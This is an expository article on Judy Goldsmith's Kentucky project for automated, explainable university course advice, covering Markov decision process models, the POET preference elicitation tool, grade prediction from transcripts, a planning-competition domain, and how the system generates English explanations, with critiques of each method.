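# Judy Goldsmith's work on automated, explainable course advice for university students

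## The Kentucky advising project and its model of student choice

Automated course advising uses software to suggest which courses a university student should take, and when. From about 2002 to 2014, Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, worked with students and colleagues on such a system for undergraduates. The system treats a degree as a series of choices with uncertain results. It calculates the best course to take next, given the student's grades so far and what the student wants, and then explains why in a paragraph of ordinary English. The team built and tested components of the system but not a finished service.

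Goldsmith earned her doctorate in mathematics at the University of Wisconsin in 1988 and is a professor and associate chair of computer science at the University of Kentucky, according to the Kentucky directory. Her research interests include computational complexity (how much time and memory solving a problem takes), planning under uncertainty, how AI systems handle preferences, and computer ethics.

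### The advising problem

The University of Kentucky requires students in its colleges of Engineering and of Arts and Sciences to meet an advisor every semester before registering for the next semester's courses. The advisor, who may be a professor or a member of the administrative staff, has to know the degree requirements, the courses planned for future semesters, and the chains of prerequisites. *Lessons Learned from Development of a Software Tool to Support Academic Advising* (Mattei, Dodson and colleagues, 2014) reports that most students see an advisor once a semester for 15 to 30 minutes. Some get a different advisor each time, and others see several advisors who don't necessarily talk to one another. An advisor may also have private aims, such as keeping up enrolment in a particular course.

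Prerequisite chains make a short advising meeting risky. A student who postpones or fails an early course delays everything that depends on it, and may not notice until two or three semesters later.

Royalty, Holland and colleagues (2002), in *POET*, wanted to automate the mechanical parts of the advisor's job, such as checking schedules and tracking progress towards the degree, without replacing the advisor. Advisors could then spend more of the meeting listening. Twelve years later, Mattei and colleagues still had much the same aim. They wanted students to explore their options before the meeting and arrive knowing more about them.

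Many other universities already used degree-audit programs, which check a transcript against the list of requirements. In 2011, Tristan Denley, the provost of Austin Peay State University in Tennessee, introduced an online course recommender there because any human advisor has advised only a limited number of students (EdSurge, *This Mathematician Brought Big Data to Advising. Then Deeper Questions Emerged*, 2017). It based its recommendations on predicted grades, the student's interests and the graduation requirements.

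Mattei and colleagues thought such tools a step in the right direction but had two complaints. One was that the tools recommended courses without giving reasons, whereas human advisors routinely explain, for example, that one class will prepare a student for another. They knew of few exceptions outside their own work. One was *Explaining Recommendations Generated by MDPs* (2008), in which Khan, Poupart and Black, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, filled in sentence templates to explain automated advice to undergraduates.

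The other complaint was that recommenders typically ignored uncertainty and its long-term effects. A student may do badly in a recommended course, and the grade changes what she should do next. In *Constructing a Dynamic Bayes Net Model of Academic Advising*, Guerin and Goldsmith (2011) similarly criticized ordinary advising, in which people often plan as if every course will go well. They pointed out that even a student with consistent A's may perform poorly at some point.

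### The people and the stages of the work

The project was first called "Bayesian Advisor". Goldsmith and Alex Dekhtyar, then a colleague in her department, described it with two co-authors in a 2001 technical report. The following summer, they and two other co-authors presented POET, a program for finding out what students want from their courses.

The team then worked on both welfare and university advising for several years. *Planning for success* (Dekhtyar, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2009) describes how anthropologists, computer scientists and social welfare case managers together built a model of welfare advising in Kentucky. Joan Mazur, a specialist in curriculum and instruction, worked on the design of the interface used to collect the case managers' knowledge. The two lines of research shared software. In *Factored MDP Elicitation and Plan Display*, Mathias, Lengacher and colleagues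 (2006) connected the preference tool from the university work and the knowledge-collecting tool from the welfare work to a planner and a program for displaying its plans.

Joshua Guerin built the model that predicts grades from old transcripts, and published an abstract titled *A Decision-Theoretic Academic Advisor* in 2011. Thomas Dodson was the first author of *A Natural Language Argumentation Interface for Explanation Generation in Markov Decision Processes* (Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith, 2011), which introduced the program that writes the explanations. In 2012, Guerin, Goldsmith and three others presented course advising as a problem for planning researchers in general, in the *Proceedings of the 3rd Workshop on the International Planning Competition*. Dodson, Mattei and colleagues, now including Guerin, published a journal article on the explanation program, *An english-language argumentation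 interface for explanation generation with Markov decision processes*, in October 2013.

Nicholas Mattei, a co-author of both explanation papers, led the April 2014 paper that reported what students and advisors thought, which Mazur co-authored. By then Mattei had moved to Australia, Dodson to a physics department in Pennsylvania, and Guerin to the University of Tennessee at Martin.

### A degree as a Markov decision process

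Both the university and the welfare work rest on the Markov decision process, or MDP, a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. It has four parts:

- a set of states, S. Here a state is a student's record so far: which courses she has taken, and with what grades.
- a set of actions, A. An action here is "take course X".
- transition probabilities, T(s′ | s, a): the chance that a student in state s who takes action a ends up in state s′.
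- a reward function, R(s): a number for how good it is to be in state s.

The Markov assumption is that what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action, not on how the student reached that state. This is less restrictive for transcripts than it sounds, because the state already contains the grades. But if the record keeps only one grade per course, a student who failed Discrete Mathematics and then passed it has the same record as one who passed the first time.

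The Kentucky models are "factored" MDPs, which represent a state as a list of variables, one for each course, instead of listing every possible student record separately. With ten courses and six possible entries for each (four passing grades, a failure, or not yet taken), there would be about 60 million records to list.

A policy, written π, is a rule that names an action for every state. Unlike the fixed four-year plan in a student handbook, it also covers the student who fails a course in her second semester. The team compared policies by their expected value, the total reward a student would receive on average by following the policy from her current state. Later rewards count for less in this total, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma), which is at least 0 and less than 1, once for every step into the future. With γ at 0.9, a grade seven steps away counts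 for slightly less than half as much as the same grade today.

Dodson and colleagues give the expected value of a state s under a policy π as

V(s) = R(s) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) × V(s′)

where the sum Σ runs over all possible next states s′. In words: the value of a student's present position is the reward it carries now, plus the discounted average value of the positions she might be in next, with each one weighted by its probability. V appears on both sides because the value of today's record depends on the value of next semester's possible records. A computer can therefore start at the end of the degree, where nothing remains to be decided, and work backwards. The end does exist in this case: credits at Kentucky become invalid after ten years, so Dodson and colleagues assumed a fixed number of steps. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected value.

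### An invented example with two semesters

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student has two semesters and can take Discrete Mathematics once, in either semester. A good grade earns four points, a pass two and a failure none, and the points count once, when she earns the grade. If she takes the course now, she has a 35% chance of a good grade and a 40% chance of a pass, so the expected value is 0.35 × 4 + 0.40 × 2 = 2.2 points.

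She could also take Calculus II first. It earns no points at all, but it may prepare her. Six times in ten she does well in it, and Discrete Mathematics is then worth 3.2 expected points. Four times in ten she does not, and Discrete Mathematics is worth the same 2.2 as before. The average is 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.4 × 2.2, or 2.8 points. Those points arrive a semester later, so with a discount factor of 0.9 they are worth 2.52 today. That beats 2.2, and the optimal policy is Calculus II now and Discrete Mathematics next. (The equation above places each reward in the state that follows the course, which would multiply both totals by another 0.9 and leave their order unchanged.)

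A recommender that counted only next semester's points would make the opposite choice, because that option earns 2.2 points next semester and the alternative earns none. This is a small example of the team's second complaint.

The advice also depends on the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. The two options tie when it equals 2.2 divided by 2.8, or about 0.79. At 0.75, waiting is worth only 2.1 points, so the advice changes to taking Discrete Mathematics immediately, even though the student and the courses are the same.

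The advice looks odd to the student because it recommends a course that earns her nothing. The policy doesn't explain why, since it only pairs her current record with "Calculus II". The full justification is that 2.52 is greater than 2.2, which is correct but would persuade hardly anyone. A reason she could use is that Calculus II tends to help people in Discrete Mathematics, but someone has to extract that from the transition probabilities.

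Royalty and colleagues decided in 2002 that the system would not reveal its grade predictions, because publishing them might affect both the student's performance and the professor's grading.

The example follows a feature of the team's own test model, in which Dodson and colleagues gave Calculus II no reward. They included the course because taking it correlates with success in Discrete Mathematics and a later algorithms course, and they wanted to be sure their program could explain such a recommendation. The invented example assumes more than a correlation, though. Students who choose Calculus II may already be better at mathematics, in which case a weaker student would gain less from taking it than the model predicts.

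### From two courses to a whole degree

An advisor could do the calculations for two courses by hand. The test model of Dodson and colleagues covered only a minor in computer science, with six courses and the high-school grade average, but it had about 2,400 states, and the diagram that stored their values had more than 10,000 end points. If each course has three possible outcomes, a student who takes six courses in a row can finish with any of 729 sets of grades, and a policy has to cover all of them and every partial record along the way.

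In *Planning for Welfare to Work*, Yi, Finkel and Goldsmith (2008) modeled a US government program that aims to return people on benefits to employment and limits each person to 60 months of support over a lifetime. The model described a client by about 50 attributes, including age, literacy, confidence and number of children. Its 15 actions were activities such as literacy training, community college or a group job search. Rewards came from the client's preferences, on a five-step scale from "must have" (worth 1) to "can't have" (worth −1). The actions had no cost in the model because the anthropologists had learned from interviews that case managers do not calculate the cost of services.

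Case managers also supplied the probabilities. Because few people can fill in large probability tables, the team designed a simpler form called the "bowtie". The expert lists what makes an activity likely to succeed, then what changes if it does. The knot in the middle of the bowtie represents the activity's success. Software then converts the expert's answers into numbers.

A standard solver ran out of memory on the resulting model. The solver keeps its tables small by merging states that have the same value, but so many states in the welfare model had different values that merging did little to shrink the tables. Yi and colleagues gave up on computing a complete policy and instead used a method that starts from the client's current situation, looks a limited number of steps ahead, recommends one action, and recalculates at the next meeting. It could look ten steps ahead in about ten seconds.

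They tested it on three simulated clients, with 100 runs for each, and found that planning further ahead made little difference. The first client's average total reward was 14.45 when planning three steps ahead and 14.32 when planning ten, a difference that is probably noise. The simulated clients moved according to the planner's own probabilities, so the test can show how fast the method is but not whether its advice would suit real people. Planning only a few steps ahead also looks less safe for a degree, where the benefit of an early course may come only at the end of a chain of prerequisites. Dodson and colleagues planned ten steps ahead for their minor.

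A policy that a computer can calculate may still be too large for a person to take in. In *Interactive Preferences and Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Williams, Bailey and colleagues (2005) attributed this difficulty to branching. Each action can lead to many next states, and each of those to many more, so nobody can read them all at once. Their display program, PlanScan, shows one step at a time. The student sees her current record, the recommended course and a row of rectangles representing the possible results. Larger rectangles represent likelier results, and the colours range from dark blue for very desirable to dark red for very undesirable. She can click on a rectangle to move to that result, or try a course that the plan did not recommend.

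Williams and colleagues illustrated the program with an imaginary student, Petra, who wants to take a course in artificial intelligence because she hopes to write computer games. The plan recommends the course because her strong wish to take it outweighs the poor odds of doing well. While stepping through the plan, she and her advisor notice that her estimated chance of a B or better is rather low. Petra has C's in Discrete Mathematics and Logic, which the advisors who built the model considered closely related to success in artificial intelligence. PlanScan could display her grades and the estimate, but it had no component that connected the two. In the story, the human advisor warns her that the course might be hard and suggests one on programming languages, where her earlier grades give her a better chance.

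## Where the preferences, grades and rewards come from

To compare courses, a planner needs numbers for how likely each grade is and how much each result is worth to the student. The Kentucky team wrote software to estimate the grade probabilities from old transcripts and to get the values from the students themselves. But the team used a simpler model to test its explanations, one that rewarded good grades and left out everything else a student might want.

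### Asking students what they want

POET, the preference program that Royalty and colleagues presented in 2002, describes courses by attributes such as subject, professor, time of day and the skills they teach. Rating every value of every attribute, and every combination of them, would be exhausting, so after a short explanation the student picks an "archetype", a ready-made profile of a typical student's goals. The choices included working in the computer industry, going to graduate school, graduating as soon as possible, and "Party like a rock star". The archetype determines which questions appear and fills in some of the answers.

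The student then adjusts a slider for each value, such as morning classes. Each slider has a checkbox labelled "It Depends". If she ticks it, POET ignores the slider, and she says what her preference depends on and rates the combinations. At the end she was to see a summary in English or as a diagram, which she could correct before POET wrote her preferences to a file for the planner.

POET stores these answers as trees. A preference that depends on other factors has branches, while one that doesn't is a single point with a number. In one example from Royalty and colleagues, a student wants to become mathematically sophisticated and thinks a course in artificial intelligence would help. With Goldsmith as the teacher, the course is worth 5 to her in the afternoon and 3 in the morning. With a professor called Marek, it is worth 3 if she is taking 12 credits that semester and 2 if she is taking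 15. The sum over all her trees is her utility function, which the planner uses to calculate how much she values a given result. POET treats her as indifferent to anything she hasn't rated.

By 2005, Williams and colleagues had stated three assumptions behind the design: some students do not know their preferences, preferences may contradict one another, and preferences may change. The archetypes are for students who do not know their preferences, because criticizing an example is easier than starting from nothing. The 2002 version also had an "I don't know" archetype, but it included every attribute, so the least certain students got the longest list of attributes.

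POET never prompts the student to resolve contradictions in her preferences. It scores a strong preference as 2, a weak one as 1, indifference as 0, and dislikes as −1 or −2, then adds up the scores that apply. A course she strongly wants, at an hour she mildly dislikes, scores 1. The ends of the scale, "must have" and "must not have", are absolute conditions. Addition cannot resolve a conflict between two such conditions, and Williams and colleagues do not describe what happens when no timetable satisfies both.

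Converting preferences into numbers also makes assumptions about how the student weighs risk, which she never stated. If a strong preference counts exactly twice as much as a weak one, then a 50% chance of satisfying the strong one is worth as much as the certainty of satisfying the weak one. Few people think about that gamble when they move a slider. Williams and colleagues planned to try other conversions.

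A student who changes her mind moves the sliders and requests a new plan. PlanScan, the program that displays plans one step at a time, keeps each plan in its own tab with the preferences behind it, so she can compare plans and recover the ones that led to her favourite. She can also jump ahead through a series of courses, or name a subgoal and see how likely she is to reach it and how many steps it should take.

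Petra, the imaginary student who wanted to write computer games, revises her plan this way. She had rated the programming languages course very low because she had heard she would have to speak in every class. After seeing her poor odds in artificial intelligence, she decides that speaking is tolerable and changes both ratings, and the new plan recommends programming languages. Williams and colleagues conjectured that this kind of exchange leads to better plans and happier users. But Petra gives up the course she wanted because of an estimate, and she does so needlessly if the estimate is wrong. The team had decided in 2002 to keep this kind of prediction from students.

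Royalty and colleagues planned a check on the preferences but had not built it when they published. The student would rank a few ready-made plans, and POET would compare her ranking with the one her utility function implied. The researchers also considered learning preferences by watching what students do, but rejected the idea because a student would probably graduate before the system had enough data.

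### Predicting grades from old transcripts

The university already had data on students' grades. Guerin and Goldsmith wanted to use it to build a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram with probability tables that shows how this semester's record affects next semester's. Arrows run from earlier courses to the later courses they help predict. In their example, the grade in Logic and Theory of Computing depends on the grades in Introduction to Programming, Discrete Mathematics and Numerical Methods.

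The tables grow quickly as predictor courses are added. Each predictor course has six possible values (A to D, failure, or not taken), so a course with five predictors needs a table with 6⁵ = 7,776 rows, one for each combination. Each row holds six probabilities, for a total of 46,656 numbers to estimate. Even if 2,000 past students had taken the course, there would be only about one for every four rows.

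Guerin and Goldsmith turned to collaborative filtering, the technique that film and shopping sites use to predict a customer's rating from other people's ratings. Here courses replace films and grades replace ratings. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the similarity of each pair of courses by comparing the grades of students who took both. One of the two measures they tried was Pearson's correlation, which is close to 1 when students who do well in one course also tend to do well in the other.
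2. For each course, choose the most similar courses as its predictors.
3. Predict a grade by averaging the student's grades in similar courses, giving more weight to the more similar ones. An A counts as 1 and a failure as 5.
4. Run this predictor on past transcripts, and count which grades students actually received each time it predicted an A, a B and so on. These counts turn a single predicted grade into a set of probabilities.

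The formula in the third step is

predicted grade = Σ (similarity × grade) / Σ |similarity|

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student has an A in a course with similarity 0.3 and a B in one with similarity 0.6. If an A counts as 1 and a B as 2, her predicted grade is (0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 2) / 0.9, or about 1.67, which rounds to a B. If 30% of past students with a predicted B got an A, 45% a B, 15% a C and 10% something worse, those percentages go into the table row for her combination of grades.

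This needs far less data, because a few thousand transcripts are plenty to fill a small table of predicted against actual grades. The drawback is that very different students get identical probabilities. As the published algorithm is written, all courses even share one table of errors, so a predicted B is equally likely to turn into a failure in a hard theory course and in an easy one. (Elsewhere Guerin and Goldsmith describe the errors as observed "on a per-item basis", which would avoid this.)

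They tested the method on the records of about 4,760 undergraduates who were enrolled between 2000 and 2003 and had taken computer science courses. For tenfold cross-validation, they split the data at random into ten parts, built the model from nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. For comparison, they built two standard networks, which estimate the probabilities in the tables more directly. One used maximum likelihood, which picks the probabilities that best fit the observed grades, and the other used Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with a prior assumption.

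The network based on Pearson's correlation predicted the most likely grade and got 42.18% of grades wrong with ten predictors for each course. The maximum-likelihood network got 49.52% wrong with five predictors, and the Bayesian network got 49.47% wrong with seven. The Pearson network did slightly better than both with a single predictor. The fourth step seems to have helped a good deal, since collaborative filtering without it was still wrong about 49.6% of the time with 17 similar courses.

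A second measure, log-likelihood loss, is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the grade the student actually received. On this measure the new networks and the maximum-likelihood network were about equal, at 1.14 to 1.16 with two predictors, and all of them improved as predictors were added. Assuming natural logarithms, a model that always gave the true grade a probability of about 32% would score 1.15, while guessing evenly among five grades would give it 20%. I expect this measure to matter more for advice than the count of wrong grades, because an MDP planner uses the whole set of probabilities.

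The grade predicted as most likely for a student is wrong more than 40% of the time. If the errors were independent, all five predictions for a five-course semester would be right only about 6% of the time. Many of the errors are probably small, since collaborative filtering on its own was off by an average of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 of a letter grade. A wrong prediction can also still lead to the right advice. In the earlier two-semester example, taking Calculus II first remains the better choice even if the student's chance of doing well in it is 25% instead of 60%. When two courses are closer in value, a much smaller error can reverse the recommendation. Guerin and Goldsmith tested the predicted grades but not the recommendations, so their results do not show how often that would happen.

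The most accurate network is the least convenient for planning, because with ten predictors the full table for one course would have about 60 million rows. Guerin and Goldsmith therefore made the number of predictors adjustable, so that users could trade accuracy for speed.

### What the computer science minor rewards

Dodson and colleagues tested their explanation program on the small model of a computer science minor, which the team coded by hand. Its six courses are Introductory Computer Programming, Program Design and Problem Solving, Software Engineering, Discrete Mathematics, Algorithm Design and Analysis, and Calculus II. The result in each course is good, pass, fail or not taken. High-school average helps predict the results of beginners, who have no university grades yet. The model's probabilities came from past grades at Kentucky. In the model, a student may skip a prerequisite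 but will then almost certainly fail the course that requires it.

In every course but Calculus II, a good grade earns 4 points, a pass earns 2 and a failure earns none. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy collects high grades early.

None of this comes from POET. Two students with the same transcript get the same recommendation, even if one wants to go to graduate school and the other wants to party. The team had the means to do better. It had connected POET to a planner by 2006 and surveyed over 500 students about their preferences between 2009 and 2011, according to Mattei and colleagues. Dodson and colleagues wrote that other reward functions were in development.

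They also argued that whether the model was correct did not matter for their purpose, which was to find out whether a program could explain a policy. That is reasonable for testing the software, but less so once students are asked whether the advice convinces them, because a student who can't take morning classes has a good reason to reject one however well the program explains it.

### Several courses at once

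The minor model recommends one course at a time, but students usually take several. In the 2012 workshop proceedings edited by Coles and colleagues, Guerin, Goldsmith and three co-authors proposed a larger version of the problem as a test for planning programs. They thought the existing competition problems were too predictable. Programs could do well on them by assuming each action had one certain result and replanning whenever something else happened.

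Four courses that can each end in a high grade, a low grade or a failure have 81 possible combined outcomes. A student choosing up to five courses from 35 has about 384,000 possible course loads, before prerequisites rule some out. Courses taken together can also affect each other's grades. The proposal gives the example of a compilers course and a course on models of computation, which tend to improve each other's grades, while two courses with the same deadlines can lower each other's grades.

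The proposed software generates imaginary curricula. It starts from a diamond-shaped lattice, with one introductory course at the top, two on the next level, three on the third, and eventually a single course at the bottom. At first, every course is a prerequisite for every course on the next level. The software then removes links until few courses have more than one prerequisite, which makes the result resemble real departments' requirements. Even a lattice of 16 courses with four possible values each has about 4.3 billion possible transcripts.

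The proposal includes a sample probability table for CS 42, a course whose prerequisite is CS 32. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from student records.

| Result in CS 32 | High grade in CS 42 | Low grade in CS 42 | Failure in CS 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Low | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Failure | 10% | 15% | 75% |
| Not taken | 5% | 10% | 85% |

The sample reward gives 3 points for each high grade, 1 for each low grade, 0 for a failure and −5 for a course not yet taken. A real advisor would not count a failed course as progress, but this reward scores it five points above an untaken one. A planner with a free slot would therefore score higher by enrolling a student in CS 42 without CS 32, even though she has an 85% chance of failing.

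### The competition version

The organizers of the 2014 International Probabilistic Planning Competition adopted the problem. In *IPPC Discrete Track Results*, Sanner, Grzes and Hoey (2014) list it as one of four new domains and credit it to Libby Ferland, a co-author of the 2012 proposal. Each domain had ten problems, and a planner had 40 steps in each.

The competition version drops grades, so a student either passes a course or doesn't. Tolpin (2026) gives the penalties in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*: 1 point for taking a course, 2 for retaking it, and 5 for every step on which the degree is unfinished. The ten problems have 10 to 30 courses, and the student may take one course at a time in the odd-numbered problems and two in the even-numbered ones. As a useful baseline, a student who never enrols in anything loses 200 points over 40 steps.

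The course-advising domain was by far the hardest of the 2014 planning competition, according to Geißer, Keller and Mattmüller in *Delete Relaxations for Planning with State-Dependent Action Costs*. No entrant found a good policy for any problem beyond the first four. The domain is hard because taking courses loses points immediately and brings no benefit until the student has finished, so a planner that looks only a few steps ahead counts the loss but not the benefit. In tests by Geißer and his colleagues, PROST, the planner that won the competition overall, lost about 40 to 46 points on the first three problems with its standard method. On the other seven it lost about 202, slightly worse than doing nothing.

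Geißer and colleagues gave PROST a better estimate of the cost of finishing from any given point. The estimate simplifies the problem by assuming that the student can't lose anything already achieved, and adds up the costs of what remains. With it, PROST beat the score for doing nothing on all ten problems. The margin varied a lot, with PROST losing 63 points on the fourth problem, 126 on the tenth and 180 on the ninth.

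The 2018 competition used the domain again with 20 new problems. The largest number of course combinations available at one time rose from 466 to more than 100 billion, as Geißer, Speck and Keller report in *An Analysis of the Probabilistic Track of the IPC 2018*. Each planner was scored from 0 to 1 on each problem. The best planner got 1, and any planner that did no better than a random or do-nothing policy got 0. After the entrants had fixed bugs, the highest total was 6.84 out of 20.

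Tolpin more recently tried two general learning methods on problems derived from the 2014 set, without any guidance specific to course planning. The methods reliably found policies with a realistic chance of completing the degree only on the first three problems. On the harder ones, either the results varied widely between training runs or the methods settled on policies that kept the costs of each step low but never completed the degree. Tolpin was comparing how the two methods represent uncertainty, not trying to get the best possible scores, so this is weak evidence about what the best current planners could do.

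### Planners for particular colleges

A college can avoid much of this difficulty by computing a schedule instead of a policy. Christou, Vagianou and Vardoulias (2022), in *Planning Courses for Student Success at the American College of Greece*, describe software that schedules the rest of a student's degree in under ten seconds on an ordinary PC, a task that used to take department heads more than an hour per student. The software can aim for the fastest completion, a balanced workload, or the highest expected grade average, using grades predicted from the courses the student has already passed.

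A schedule doesn't specify what the student should do after failing a course, but each run takes only ten seconds, so the college can compute a new schedule every semester. This is close to the plan-again strategy that the 2012 proposal was designed to outperform. Replanning may not leave room for bad luck, for example by starting a long prerequisite chain early in case the student has to repeat a course. The practical value of leaving that room probably depends on how often students fail and how long the chains are.

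*A Course Planning Wizard based on Markov Decision Process* (Gunay and Say, 2025) also uses an MDP. It proposes a tool for data science students at Georgia Gwinnett College, where advisors often have more than forty students each. Like the Kentucky grade model, the tool draws on the records of past students. Gunay and Say want to reduce students' reliance on advisors, whereas the Kentucky team wanted to prepare students for the advising meeting. *Using a Chat Interface for a Data-Driven Course Planning Wizard* (Bolay, Doloc-Mihu and Gunay, 2026) extends the work to all information technology majors and adds a chat-style interface. The system ranks courses using the curriculum requirements and past students' success in each course. These inputs correspond to Kentucky's prerequisites and grade predictions, but neither serves the purpose of POET.

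## How the system writes its explanation

A policy might recommend Program Design and Problem Solving to a student who has done well in Introductory Computer Programming and Calculus II, but it gives her only the name of the course. Dodson and colleagues wrote a program to give her reasons. The first part searches the planning model for later courses that the recommended course should help with, the second looks up how past students did, and the third turns both results into English. A college without suitable records can leave out the second part.

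### Comparing pairs of courses

The program justifies a course mainly by what it does for the course after it. To measure this, it calculates the value of taking two courses in a given order and following the optimal policy from then on:

V₂(s, a₁, a₂) = R(s) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a₁) × [R(s′) + γ × Σ T(s″ | s′, a₂) × V(s″)]

This is the earlier value equation with the first two choices fixed. The student takes course a₁, which leads to some record s′. She then takes a₂, whatever s′ is, and follows the policy from the resulting record s″. V(s″) covers the rest of the degree, so the equation still counts benefits that come much later.

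The program then compares the recommended course, π(s), with an alternative aᵢ when the same course a follows each of them. The difference is the action factored differential value, or AFDV:

Δ(aᵢ, a) = V₂(s, π(s), a) − V₂(s, aᵢ, a)

In the earlier two-semester example, the recommended order, Calculus II followed by Discrete Mathematics, was worth 2.52 points. Starting with Discrete Mathematics instead is worth 2.2 points, because the student can take the course only once and scheduling it again in the second semester adds nothing. The AFDV is the difference, 0.32. Because it is positive, the program can add the reason missing from the policy, that Calculus II helps with Discrete Mathematics.

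The computer science minor has six courses, so each recommendation has five alternatives and six possible next courses, or 30 AFDVs. The program reduces these to six counts. For each next course, it counts the alternatives that beat the recommended one, meaning those with a negative AFDV:

x(a) = the number of alternatives aᵢ for which Δ(aᵢ, a) < 0

The system then mentions the next courses with the lowest count, and can add those with the second lowest. In the example that Dodson and colleagues give for Program Design and Problem Solving, the count is 0 for Software Engineering and Discrete Mathematics, 1 for Algorithm Design and Analysis, and 2 for everything else. The student reads that the course will "best prepare" her for the first two and will "additionally" prepare her for the third, but she doesn't learn that one alternative scored higher for the third. The count also ignores the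 size of the differences, so an alternative that scores a hundredth of a point higher counts as much as one that scores two points higher.

The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of actions. It is trivial for six courses, and the program writes its explanations in real time. It would be a problem if each action were a whole semester's course load, because the 384,000 possible loads in the team's 2012 planning problem would make nearly 150 billion pairs to evaluate. Dodson and colleagues suggested calculating the values in advance for very large problems.

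They also sketched how to explain a recommendation of several courses at once. The program would first justify each course, then any small group that belongs together, and finally the whole set, for instance by noting that students with similar records do best with about 15 credits. In 2014, Mattei and colleagues still listed recommending several courses per semester as future work.

### Where the comparison fails

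"Best prepare" is too strong, because V₂ includes the points that the first course earns by itself. Suppose a student has two semesters left and can choose from three unrelated courses that are certain to earn her 4, 3 and 2 points. With any discounting, she should take the four-point course first. Before discounting, taking that course and then the three-point course earns 7 points, while taking the two-point course and then the three-point course earns only 5. The program would therefore rate the four-point course as the best preparation for the three-point course, although the two are unrelated. Subtracting the first course's own points would not fully fix this, since V₂ also includes everything she does later.

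The AFDVs can also count against the best course. In another invented example, a student chooses between a broad course and a general course, neither of which earns points itself. The result of the broad course will show whether she is better suited to theory or to programming, and the two are equally likely. If she is better suited to theory, an advanced theory course will then be worth 10 points to her and an advanced programming course nothing. The values are reversed if she is better suited to programming. After the general course, either advanced course is worth 6 points. There is no discounting.

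A student who follows the policy takes the broad course, waits for the result and picks the advanced course that suits her. This is worth 10 points, against 6 for the alternative. But the AFDVs fix the advanced course in advance:

| First course | Then theory | Then programming | Then whichever is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad course (recommended) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| General course | 6 | 6 | 6 |

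Both AFDVs are −1. If someone asked the program to justify the general course instead, both would be +1, and it could write that the general course best prepares her for both theory and programming. Dodson and colleagues wrote that the AFDVs of the optimal action always add up to at least as much as those of any other action. But in this example, they add up to −2 for the optimal course and +2 for the worse one.

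The broad course is valuable because the student can choose again once she knows her result, and V₂ removes that choice. This is a serious gap, since adapting to results is the main advantage of a policy over a fixed plan. The gap may rarely matter in the minor, where a good grade in one course is unlikely to make another less worthwhile. I expect it to matter more in a degree with several specializations.

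Dodson and colleagues acknowledged that the method could fail to single out the recommended action, but called such cases rare. When it does fail, the program instead gives the explanation that the course is best because it leads to the greatest expected reward. This explanation is true but uninformative, and the AFDVs were meant to replace it.

They also limited their claim that the method works in any field to models with no negative rewards, because gains and losses might cancel out within the two steps. POET's scores for dislikes would violate this restriction. The restriction doesn't remove the problem, because the theory-or-programming example has no negative rewards and still fails. Also, when the number of steps is fixed, adding the same constant to every reward can make them all positive without changing any AFDV.

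The rule for choosing which courses to mention also assumes that the policy is optimal. When a degree is too large to solve exactly, a planner can supply only an approximate policy, and Dodson and colleagues expected the explanations to remain consistent but be less convincing.

### Evidence from past students

Case-based explanation supports advice with what happened to past students in a similar position. The Kentucky program had 2,693 grades in the six courses, from 955 students who started at the university between 2001 and 2004. A case consists of one earlier grade, a course taken later, and the grade in that course. For example, a student who got an A in Introductory Computer Programming and later a B in Program Design and Problem Solving supplies one case. If she had also taken Calculus II before the second course, her Calculus II grade and the same B would form another.

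For each relevant grade on the student's record, the program compares the results of everyone who had that grade and went on to the recommended course with the results of everyone who took the course. Dodson and colleagues had considered showing the student one or two people with nearly the same transcript, but they pooled the cases because some of the records that the model allows match few past students or none.

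The paper illustrates this with the following counts for Program Design and Problem Solving. (It prints the share of good grades among all students as 0.47, but 300 out of 650 is 46%.)

| Past students who took the course | Total | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 650 | 300 (46%) | 250 (38%) | 100 (15%) |
| Good grade in Introductory Computer Programming | 200 | 130 (65%) | 40 (20%) | 30 (15%) |
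| Good grade in Calculus II | 150 | 100 (67%) | 30 (20%) | 20 (13%) |

Both groups got good grades more often than students in general, so the program tells the student that a good grade in either course makes a good grade in the next course more likely. If anything, this comparison understates the difference, because "students in general" includes both groups. Among the 450 students without a good grade in Introductory Computer Programming, only 170, or 38%, got a good grade in the next course.

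The result depends heavily on what counts as success. If fair grades count too, students who did well in Introductory Computer Programming have practically no advantage, since 85% of them succeeded, the same as for all students. The person who sets up the program chooses the threshold for success, and Dodson and colleagues presented the ability to adjust it to users' preferences as a useful feature.

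Even a large difference is weak support for taking this course next. It suggests that the student will do well in the course, but students who do well in one course tend to do well in others, so the program could probably generate much the same explanation for Software Engineering or Discrete Mathematics.

A struggling student may get no such warning, because the published rule keeps only the comparisons in which past students did better than average. If students with grades like hers usually did badly in the recommended course, the program leaves that out, so an accurate explanation can still make her chances look better than they are.

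### Putting it into English

A file called the concept base supplies the wording. It translates the model's abbreviations into course names, grades and verb phrases, and holds the sentence templates. Without these translations and templates, the program would recommend "act PDPS" to a student with "var ICP = Good", but they are optional. The only required part of the file is an ordering of the possible grades, with a marker separating grades that have value from those that don't. The same line separates success from failure for the past students.

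Keeping the wording in a separate file lets a designer adapt the program to another field without rewriting its logic. Khan and colleagues had proposed a similar optional file at Waterloo in 2008. One of its uses was to mark a failed course as undesirable even when the model did not assign it a low reward.

The finished paragraph for Program Design and Problem Solving has five sentences. The first names the course and mentions that the program examined possible future courses. The second describes it as "the optimal course with regards to your current grades" and to the courses available. The next two give the results of the AFDV comparison, naming Software Engineering and Discrete Mathematics, then Algorithm Design and Analysis. The last states that the student is more likely to get an A or B in the recommended course if she has an A or B in Introductory Computer Programming or in Calculus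 II.

The paragraph contains no numbers. It also leaves out the simplest reason for taking the course, that the minor requires it. The concept base includes text telling students that recommendations depend on their past grades and preferences, but the model of the minor had no individual preferences.

When the program needs to express a probability, it uses a verbal scale:

- above 0.8: "very likely"
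- above 0.5: "likely"
- below 0.5: "unlikely"
- below 0.2: "very unlikely"

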